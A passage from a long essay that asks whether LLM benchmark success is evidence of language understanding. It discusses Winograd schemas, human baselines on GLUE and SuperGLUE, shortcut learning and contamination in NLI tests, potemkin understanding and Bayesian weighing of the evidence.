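Defenders of LLMs can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a system that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis can surely understand what a doctor wants to know. That inference is almost always safe for people, because every mathematician learned to interpret ordinary remarks long before learning what a prime number is.

LLMs didn't acquire their abilities in that order. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses its title phrase to describe this unevenness, in which skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks among people but often doesn't among AI systems. Proving a statement in Lean and understanding the doctor's question aren't even similar tasks. A Lean statement spells out every condition, and the prover doesn't have to guess a speaker's purpose. The doctor's question uses easy words, but the listener has to supply nearly everything that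 makes it worth asking.

The proof still matters to the debate in a limited way. It defeats the general claim that LLMs can't reason, and any argument against understanding that depends on that claim. It may also provide a little direct evidence of understanding. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A system has to interpret a mathematician's guidance to benefit from it. But mathematicians are unusually explicit when they discuss a proof, so following them is easier than following Betsy.

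Freelance work is closer to the doctor's question, because clients rarely state everything they want. An agent that delivers what a client would accept has probably worked out some of what the client left unsaid, so the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about understanding people than any theorem. Failures are harder to interpret, because the index records only whether the finished work is good enough. An agent may fail because it misread the client, or because it knew what the client wanted and couldn't produce it.

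## The argument from benchmark success to understanding

Critics who deny that LLMs understand language usually begin with the models' mistakes. Defenders begin with how much the models get right. If a system answers thousands of varied questions about texts as well as people do, they argue, it very probably understands the texts. The argument has four premises:

1. People need to understand language to do the tasks in the tests.
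2. LLMs now do these tasks about as well as people, across many kinds of task and on items they have not met before.
3. Understanding explains this record better than any rival explanation does.
4. Nobody has offered a better public test, meaning one that both sides could run and whose result both would accept.

The conclusion is that LLMs probably understand language, at least as far as the tests reach.

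The argument concludes only that language models probably understand language, so it doesn't require benchmark success to entail understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such success doesn't entail general intelligence. It doesn't entail understanding either, but a doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever isn't relying on entailment. Such an inference stands until someone finds another explanation that fits the evidence about as well.

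Few people dispute that humans need to understand language to do well on language benchmarks. AL Jallad and colleagues recommend natural language inference as a test because deciding whether one sentence follows from another takes skills ranging from parsing grammar to high-level reasoning. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, remarks that nobody really understands "Robert woke up" without inferring that there is a Robert and that he is the one who woke. But a machine might do the same tasks in a different way from people. Some of the best-informed people in the field overlooked that possibility when they designed a test in the early 2010s.

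### Turing's game and Levesque's suitcase

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that instead of arguing about whether machines can think, we ask whether a machine could behave in ways that we would say required thought in a person. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with the machine, at length and on any subject. Turing suggested that if she can't tell it from a human, we should be prepared to say that it thinks.

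Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), accepted Turing's emphasis on behaviour but disliked his test because a machine has to lie to pass it, for instance about how tall it is, and because free conversation lets a program dodge questions. In the Loebner competition, which was based on Turing's idea, the judges had only five minutes, and the winning programs filled the time with jokes and canned small talk.

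The three researchers wanted questions with one short, obvious answer. They considered entailment pairs but found entailment too unclear. If a news report says that someone has recovered Munch's painting "The Scream", most readers will agree that the painting was worth more than $1,000, though the report doesn't entail it. Levesque had instead suggested a kind of sentence pair that Terry Winograd used in 1972. The two sentences in a Winograd schema differ by a word or two, and that difference changes what an ambiguous pronoun in them refers to. The SuperGLUE item about Mark's lies to Pete is one half of a schema.

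The standard example, which Saba later borrowed, is a sentence about a trophy that won't go into a suitcase because "it" is too big. An object doesn't fit in a container when the object is too large or the container is too small, so "it" must be the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. The sentence doesn't state the fact about sizes, so the reader has to supply it.

The swapped word makes the test hard to cheat. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase both times, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule that ignores the swapped word gets only half the answers right on average.

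The designers also excluded sentences in which the swapped word gives the answer away. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program can work out who "they" are just by knowing that pills can't be pregnant. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar because racecars are commonly associated with speed.

Levesque and colleagues thought 50 such questions would be enough, and that a person could answer them in about 25 minutes. A program that guessed would have about two chances in a billion of getting 45 or more right. Their stronger claim is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense we usually reserve for people. Their weaker claim, which they preferred to defend, is that it is very probably doing something we would say shows thinking when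 a person does it.

### How the schemas were solved

Levesque and colleagues expected success to come from programs that store knowledge explicitly and reason with it, much as McShane's do, but they were willing to accept a statistical solution if one worked better.

In the only formal contest, held in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems drawn from real texts, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others stored only the knowledge that the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new ones. In 2019, researchers began to take large pre-trained language models and train them further on thousands of pronoun problems. On a standard set of 273 schema sentences, scores rose from 72.5% in May to 90.1% in November, compared with around 95% for people.

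Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's three designers, co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that the test had been natural for people and easy to mark but had failed as a measure of common sense. The test relied on the assumption that because people use everyday knowledge to resolve such pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of problem without addressing understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

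The test also covered only pronouns that refer to something named in the text. It left out sentences like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where "they" means the staff, who haven't been mentioned.

This history weakens the argument from success, since the test was carefully built and its own designers stopped believing in it once machines passed. But their reasons apply better to the systems of 2019 than to those of 2026. Kocijan and colleagues worried that a model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to use its knowledge of containers only for that task. A current chatbot uses one network to resolve the pronoun, give advice on packing the suitcase and write a program that packs it. Kocijan and colleagues also suggested tests that might be more convincing, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots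 now do both routinely. Defenders of the argument can fairly complain that critics reject each test after machines pass it.

Critics fairly reply that open-ended tasks are hard to score. Kocijan and colleagues noticed that the easiest tests to score tend to be the least conclusive. The premise that nobody has offered a better public test may well be true, but it gives the argument little support if every available test is poor.

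### The scores and the people behind the human baselines

The record on broader tests looks much the same, and each new test was meant to be harder than the last:

| Test | Early score | Later score | Estimated human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (273 sentences) | 72.5% (May 2019) | 90.1% (November 2019) | About 95% |
| GLUE | 70.0 (2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (May 2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) | 89.8 |
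| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (March 2023) | About 90%, for experts |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | No single figure |

Hendrycks and colleagues reported the early MMLU score, which is GPT-3's, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the later one. Specialists in dozens of subjects wrote the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so no single person could be expected to do well on all of it. Phan and colleagues reported the 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported the 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, and these may account for part of the rise.

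What it means for a model to have "passed human performance" depends on who the humans were. Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired online workers, gave each of them brief instructions and 20 practice examples, and had them label up to 500 test items per task. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority answer counted. A majority usually beats a typical individual, which makes the baseline harder to pass. But the workers weren't experts. They scored 66.4 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, while a panel of linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative.

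Some of the models' advantage came from learning how the labellers judged examples. When deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. It had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that matched the labels. Learning what Quora's labellers counted as "the same" didn't give BERT a better grasp of English. With only 500 training examples per task, BERT's overall GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

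SuperGLUE's human scores come from several studies with different procedures, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that they are unreliable. The average score also hides differences between tasks. Microsoft's DeBERTa was the first model to beat the human average of 89.8, scoring 89.9 in late December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 about a week later. According to the results in *DeBERTa* (2020), the combined system was ahead of people on three of the eight tasks and behind on five. Its higher average came mainly from MultiRC, a set of questions about paragraphs, where it did much better than people, who scored only 81.8 on one measure. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd schemas, people scored 100 and the system 95.9. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) therefore cautioned that the result did not mean AI had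 surpassed people on every task.

These details weaken the claim of "superhuman" performance more than they weaken the argument, which needs only rough equality with people across many tasks. The premise's claim about new items is harder to support. Porada found that language models did well on standard pronoun tests but often failed after slight changes to the context that a person would be expected to handle. Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Success on newly written questions, in research mathematics and in paid freelance work is better evidence than any score on an old public test, because a model can't have trained on the answers.

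### Who makes the argument

In December 2021, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, made an early case for LLM understanding based on conversations with LaMDA, the company's dialogue model. Mitchell and Krakauer quote him as writing that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". He also argued that statistics amount to understanding in any testable sense. But Levesque and colleagues thought conversations were the easiest kind of evidence to fake. People readily credit a fluent program with understanding, as they did with ELIZA in the 1960s.

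Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, accepted on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that large language models only predict the next word, but said that predicting it really well requires understanding the sentences. He had given GPT-4 a puzzle in which the rooms of a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade.

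The puzzle is good evidence because Hinton meant it to test reasoning and the answer depends on combining several facts, but it is only one item. His general claim repeats the assumption that misled the designers of the Winograd schemas, that doing the task well requires understanding. Understanding is an excellent way to predict the next word, but it may not be the only way.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It claims that current LLMs have general intelligence, defined as enough breadth and depth of ability, judged by comparison with clear cases such as humans. A pocket calculator doesn't have general intelligence, however well it calculates. The definition doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either.

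In the University of California's account of the article, Johnson describes its three proposed levels of evidence. The lowest is roughly what Turing asked for, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. According to the article, the leading models had reached the first two levels.

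For the conversational level, Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual person. The result is real, but the researchers had told the model to adopt a humanlike persona, and each conversation lasted only five minutes, so both of Levesque and colleagues' complaints about the Turing test apply. Performance at the expert level is much better evidence.

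Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers now design systems to produce the signals Turing meant as evidence of thought, so it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. The objection is strong against tests of whether a model sounds human, since developers train models to be pleasant to talk to, but weak against a model's solution to an unsolved problem in mathematics, because training a model to sound like a mathematician does not produce a valid proof.

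The *Nature* article is about general intelligence, and whether its argument extends to understanding language depends on which account of understanding one starts from. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion of the article on a philosophy news site, includes readers' objections to how the article handles this step. One reader quotes the claim that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This is a version of the ability account, so someone who requires an internal state that represents the world, or who agrees with Searle, will not accept it as a definition, though they may still count the ability as evidence.

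In the last large survey of researchers in the field, in 2022, respondents split 51% to 49% on whether a text-trained model could understand language. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language, which means that many of those who thought a text-trained model could understand language doubted that benchmarks would reveal it. The survey took place before ChatGPT came out and asked what was possible in principle, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think about the models of 2026.

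### Putting the inference into numbers

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes it easier to see where the two sides part. Let U mean that a system understands the kind of language a test covers. Then:

P(U | pass) / P(not U | pass) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(pass | U) / P(pass | not U)]

The left side is the odds that the system understands, given that it passed the test. The first ratio on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the probability that the system would pass if it understood, divided by the probability that it would pass if it didn't.

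Suppose two people start with even odds that a system understands language, and both think a system with understanding would pass a benchmark 95% of the time. The first thinks a system without understanding would pass 5% of the time, so after a pass the odds become 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1 in favour of understanding. The second thinks it would pass 60% of the time, so the odds become 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. Their odds differ only because they disagree about how often a system without understanding would pass.

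The designers of the Winograd schemas changed their estimate of the chance that a system without understanding could pass their test. In 2012 they thought it "wildly implausible" that word statistics could settle the example about the town councillors and the demonstrators, so such a system had almost no chance of passing. By 2022 systems had met the 2012 standard, or very nearly, but the designers had seen how they did it and put the chance much higher.

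A system without understanding is more likely to pass a test if, for example, the wording of the questions contains clues or the test items appeared in its training data. It is less likely to pass if the questions are new, or if it must pass a variety of tests that have different weaknesses. Suppose a system that understands has a 95% chance of passing each test, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance. If the results are independent, ten passes multiply the odds that the system understands by about 99. If a single trick would get a system without understanding through all ten tests, the passes multiply the odds by only about 1.6 at most. Passing both a pronoun test and an entailment test may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than passing one of them and also completing a client's project.

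The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A reader who accepts Bender and Koller's argument that nothing can learn meaning from form alone may start with odds of 1 to 99 that a model trained only on text understands language. Even after the 19-fold update, the chance of understanding is then only about 16%. But few people are so sure, and most of the public argument is about how the models pass the benchmarks.

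### Whether any behaviour could count

Some critics think that passing a test can't make it any more likely that a system understands language. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Searle's Chinese room argument is similar, with a clerk in place of the table.

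Levesque and colleagues dismiss Searle's argument because they think a system that behaved so well without understanding would probably not fit in the universe. The arithmetic supports this claim for a lookup table. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

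Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example shows that good output and intelligence are different things. This defeats a definition of understanding as passing tests, but not the inference from passing tests to understanding, which needs only that systems that pass without understanding are rare among those that someone could actually build. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

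Maudlin is more persuasive about what else counts as evidence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues point out that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and they ask that machines be treated the same way. Maudlin answers that we know a great deal about other people besides their behaviour, above all that their brains are like ours. A shopper can safely judge fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but not after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit. In Bayesian terms, a correct answer from an unaided person is better evidence of understanding than the same answer from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. The machine's answer still counts for something, and evidence about how the machine produced it can count as well.

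If behaviour is no evidence of understanding, a system must be equally likely to pass any given test with or without understanding. If that probability were 0.95, the system would fail 5% of the time either way, so a mistake such as advising someone to walk to the car wash would be no evidence against understanding. Critics rightly treat such mistakes as evidence. Suppose instead that a system passes with probability 0.95 if it understands and 0.60 if it doesn't. Starting from even odds, a failure makes the odds 8 to 1 against understanding (0.40/0.05), while a pass makes them only about 1.6 to 1 in favour (0.95/0.60). A critic can therefore consistently give a model's mistakes more weight than its successes, but must give the successes some weight.

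## Tests that can be passed without understanding

How strongly passing a test suggests understanding depends on how often a system that doesn't understand would also pass. Researchers can roughly estimate this by removing words that a person would need to work out the answers and seeing how far a system's score falls. If the test measures understanding, the score should drop to about the level of guessing. On one of the most widely used NLU benchmarks, scores stay well above that level.

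### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A driving test held in an empty car park may be fair and consistent, but it has low construct validity as a test of driving in traffic, because people who can't drive in traffic can pass it.

Social scientists worry about validity because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly. Porada uses temperature as an example. Temperature is the average kinetic energy of a substance's molecules, which people can't see, so they read thermometers, and each reading reflects the temperature plus some error. If two thermometers agree, that is a reason to trust both. If the reading on one of them also rises whenever the sun comes out, that thermometer is partly measuring sunshine.

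Two tests of the same language ability should rank systems in roughly the same order, and neither should reward anything but that ability. Porada applied these checks to tests of coreference, the ability to tell that "Robert" and "he" refer to the same person, and found that popular benchmarks define coreference differently and rank systems differently.

People disagree about what understanding is, but some tests of it are invalid whichever account is right. If a system can identify how two sentences are related when it is given only one of them, the test isn't measuring whether it understood both.

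### One sentence out of two

In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found this problem in SNLI and MNLI, two large NLI benchmarks. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier had no premise to compare each hypothesis with, yet it picked the right label for about 67% of SNLI items and 53% of MNLI items. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%.

The clues came from how people wrote the items. Paid workers received a premise and had to write one sentence that follows from it (entailment), one that it rules out (contradiction) and one that it leaves open (neutral). In one SNLI item, the premise is that a woman who sells bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral sentence is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that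 she is not taking money for any of them.

The workers could quickly contradict a sentence by adding "not", write a neutral one by adding a motive, and write one that follows by making the original vaguer. The classifier had learned their habit of using these shortcuts, which was enough to label many items without using the premise.

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for another shortcut. In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise usually follows from it, so a system could do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words match. They built a test called HANS, in which that rule is wrong half the time. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but in the premise the actor paid the doctor.

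BERT, which had scored about 84% on MNLI, was right on nearly all the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does follow, but on fewer than one in five of those in which it doesn't. Random guessing would have got about half of the latter right. This is stronger evidence than the hypothesis-only result, which showed only that a system could label many items without understanding them. BERT's errors on HANS were the ones that relying on word overlap would produce, which suggests that BERT did rely on it.

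Winograd schemas, which were designed to exclude such clues, also contained some. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a Science News article by Ananya, describes a schema in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so when the word is "repaired", a system can choose the roof without picturing the accident. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered schemas so that they made no sense and people wouldn't be expected to answer them. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was still right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

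### Deleting the nouns

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on thousands of labelled examples from the benchmark itself, so the models could learn its quirks. LLMs usually answer from a short instruction, so they might not have this problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* by comparing eight LLMs with a RoBERTa model they had trained on MNLI.

Researchers damaged the questions, for example by shuffling the words or deleting every noun. Suppose the premise is "The waiter spilled coffee on a customer" and the hypothesis is "The waiter never spilled any coffee." Without nouns, the system gets "The spilled on a" and "The never spilled any". A reader can't tell who spilled what, but "never" remains and points to contradiction. In earlier experiments, people had found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

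To compare systems that start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate how much of its advantage over guessing each system keeps:

R = 100 × (d − c) / (s − c)

Here s is the system's accuracy on the intact test, d is its accuracy on the damaged one, and c is the accuracy of guessing. An R of 100 means the damage did not lower accuracy, and an R of 0 means the system does no better than guessing. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. MNLI has three labels, so c is 33.3%. Removing the nouns therefore cut RoBERTa's lead over chance from 54.5 points to 39.5, which gives an R of about 72.

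They ran the same experiment on ANLI, a benchmark from 2020. Its makers asked workers to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model, which made the hypotheses less likely to give away the answer.

| System | MNLI, intact (% right) | MNLI advantage kept without nouns (%) | ANLI, intact (% right) | ANLI advantage kept without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
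| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning model) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answered without writing out any reasoning kept 36 to 72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models learned from the same data and kept almost the same share on MNLI, though one has more than four times as many parameters as the other. The gap between the two benchmarks appears in all the systems that answered this way, from a small 2019 model to LLMs from 2026, so it comes mostly from the benchmarks.

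Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model tested, kept about as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only 400 items per task, and one model can't show that reasoning models in general are exceptions to the pattern.

Damaging the text also made the LLMs repeat one answer more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same label for 87% of the MNLI items without nouns, up from 52% for the intact ones. Where they could, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. DeepSeek kept 49% of its advantage with the correction and would have seemed to keep only 22% without it.

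When the researchers removed the nouns from MNLI's training data but not from its test data, RoBERTa still scored 85.8%, two points below normal. It had learned nearly all it needed for MNLI from sentences that don't name the people or things they are about.

### Recognising an old question

MNLI has been public for years, and LLMs learn from text taken from all over the web, so a model might recognise a question from its training data even with the nouns missing. The presence of test items in training data is called contamination, and it is a real problem for some benchmarks. According to Ananya, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench and DROP were in GPT-4's training data.

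If LLMs do so well without nouns because they memorised test items, they should do best on items whose text was in their training data. If they use shortcuts, they should do best on items where words in the hypothesis give the answer away, and that advantage should disappear when those words are removed.

To look for signs of memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for runs of 13 words from each item. They found the Wikipedia premises of 72% and 71% of the items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but the premises of only 21% of the MNLI items. Yet the models did worse on damaged ANLI items than on damaged MNLI items. Within each benchmark, the researchers also compared items whose premise was in the data with the rest. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was less than a point. Seven differences were statistically significant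 at the usual threshold, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

This search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a reworded or reformatted version of MNLI. Nobody outside the companies can search the data for the commercial models, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't rule out that those models had memorised MNLI.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers trained a classifier on hypotheses alone, as Gururangan had done, and it got 54.3% of MNLI items right. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy 7.5 points less on those items than on the rest, and removing the whole premise lowered it 18.1 points less.

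The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs. The sentences about the waiter become "waiter spilled coffee customer" and "waiter spilled coffee", and without the word "never" the pair looks like an entailment. Performance then fell more on the easy items than on the hard ones, as the shortcut explanation predicts, but this pattern was clear in only three of the eight LLMs, the two OLMo models and Qwen. It was absent or patchy in the others.

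### Items that no model had seen

The researchers' best evidence comes from 368 new items. They took sentences that Wikipedia editors had written after 1 September 2026 and had two LLMs that weren't in the experiment write hypotheses for them. For 168 items, the LLMs imitated MNLI. For another 148, they were told to avoid the known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired old and new versions of sentences in Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled every item without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the items whose labels matched it.

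No model could have memorised these items. Yet with the nouns removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their advantage on the items in MNLI's style (50 to 75%) than on the items without giveaways (37 to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven LLMs tested showed the reverse, keeping 42 to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74% on the others. Even the models that had shown no clear sign of using shortcuts on MNLI itself used them here.

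The models still kept 37 to 57% on the items without giveaways, which suggests that some of what they kept came from legitimate inference. A sentence without nouns still has verbs and adjectives, and a reader can sometimes infer something from them. So not everything that RoBERTa kept on MNLI should be attributed to shortcuts. The gap between the two styles is a better measure of the shortcut, and it ranges from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen3.8-27B.

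The LLMs scored 93 to 98% on the undamaged items without giveaways. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models can draw the inference when no cue is available, but that MNLI can't distinguish a system that draws it from one that uses the cue. They write that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding", which they see as a matter of degree.

That is right about MNLI but too sweeping for benchmarks in general. A score is weaker evidence of understanding the more easily a system could get it in some other way. Their new items have no known giveaways, so a score of 95% on them is better evidence than 95% on MNLI. It isn't conclusive, because the set is small, most items were checked by only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker. LLMs also wrote the hypotheses, which may have made them easy for other LLMs.

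A system can also do well on a reading test without reading the passage if it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. A classifier that got only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions doesn't reveal the answers. Without the passages, however, the LLMs kept 64 to 89% of their advantage over guessing on the yes/no questions, probably because they had learned the medicine in training. Using medical knowledge is a legitimate way to answer, but it makes a high BioASQ score weak evidence that a model understood the passage.

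Another way to check a right answer is to ask the question again in different words. Ananya describes an experiment in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues took NLI items that LLMs had labelled correctly and slightly reworded the hypotheses, changing "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face", for example. People judged the meaning to be the same, but on items from outside their training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the idea behind the experiment is still good, because someone who understands a sentence should get a whole group of related questions right.

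### Defining a haiku and writing one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turned that idea into a general objection to giving LLMs human exams. A school exam has only a few questions on each topic, but teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one good question exposes the mistake.

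They call a set of questions that does this a keystone. Let X be all the strings that matter for a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it treats as a valid use of the concept and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone S is a smallest possible set of strings such that if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*, so a person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept.

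A test that shows understanding in people may not show it in an LLM, because an LLM may misinterpret a concept in ways no person would. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where an LLM answers every question on such a test correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that created an impression of something that wasn't there. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't rhyme.

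"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven LLMs on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models were first asked to define each concept, since a correct definition would usually be taken as a sign of understanding in a person. They did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

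The 0.55 is twice the models' error rate, so they classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly. The researchers doubled the rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, since someone who guesses at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The other two rates are plain shares of wrong answers, because guessing wouldn't produce a correct sonnet half the time.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that doubling makes the results look worse than they are. Doubling does make the results easy to misread, but the post then halves all three rates, which wrongly cuts the failure rates for generating and editing to 20%.

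The post's other objections are better. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The researchers also never gave the tasks to people. They print examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they selected the worst cases. The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and takes the results as some evidence that LLMs generalise badly.

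Another weakness of the formal definition is that a single wrong answer is enough for potemkin understanding, since f ≠ f* if the two differ on even one string. By this definition, a poet who defines the haiku correctly but once miscounts a line has potemkin understanding. The framework doesn't allow for slips, which are common in people and often poor evidence of what they understand.

Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality could need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all the game theory generation tasks, but Claude 3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing for the psychology concepts. The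 gap between defining a concept and using it therefore seems to depend on how fiddly the task is, rather than being universal.

In psychology, the models had trouble with classification, which required them to judge whether Reddit posters showed a given bias. Experts hired online had set the correct answers by majority vote, with two or three votes to at most one, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

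Two checks make the result harder to dismiss. The researchers enlarged the keystone so that a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Later answers were only modestly better. They also asked models to write examples and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether each one fitted the concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time. That is a failure under any theory of poetry or game theory, and detecting it doesn't require an outside expert's opinion.

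The reasoning models contradicted themselves much less, OpenAI's o3-mini in 1.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. But R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks.

The models in this experiment are from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates can't be carried over to the LLMs of late 2026. But a related gap still appears in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use it, for example to predict what the character will do. On one test, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using it. Across models, the gap on that test ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points, but on another test it never exceeded 8.5 points, and changing how the questions were asked closed part of the gap.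 So some LLMs do show a gap between stating something and using it, but its size depends heavily on the test.

### Was Molly kissed?

The strongest results against LLMs on plain comprehension come from a test of little besides grammar. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short statements. In one, Steve hugged Molly and "Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The answer is no, because Molly did the kissing. The statements used common verbs and proper names, with no negation, and half the correct answers were yes.

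This test has better construct validity than MNLI. The reader needs no knowledge of the world, because Molly exists only in the sentence. Word overlap doesn't help, because "Molly" and "kissed" appear whether or not anyone kissed her.

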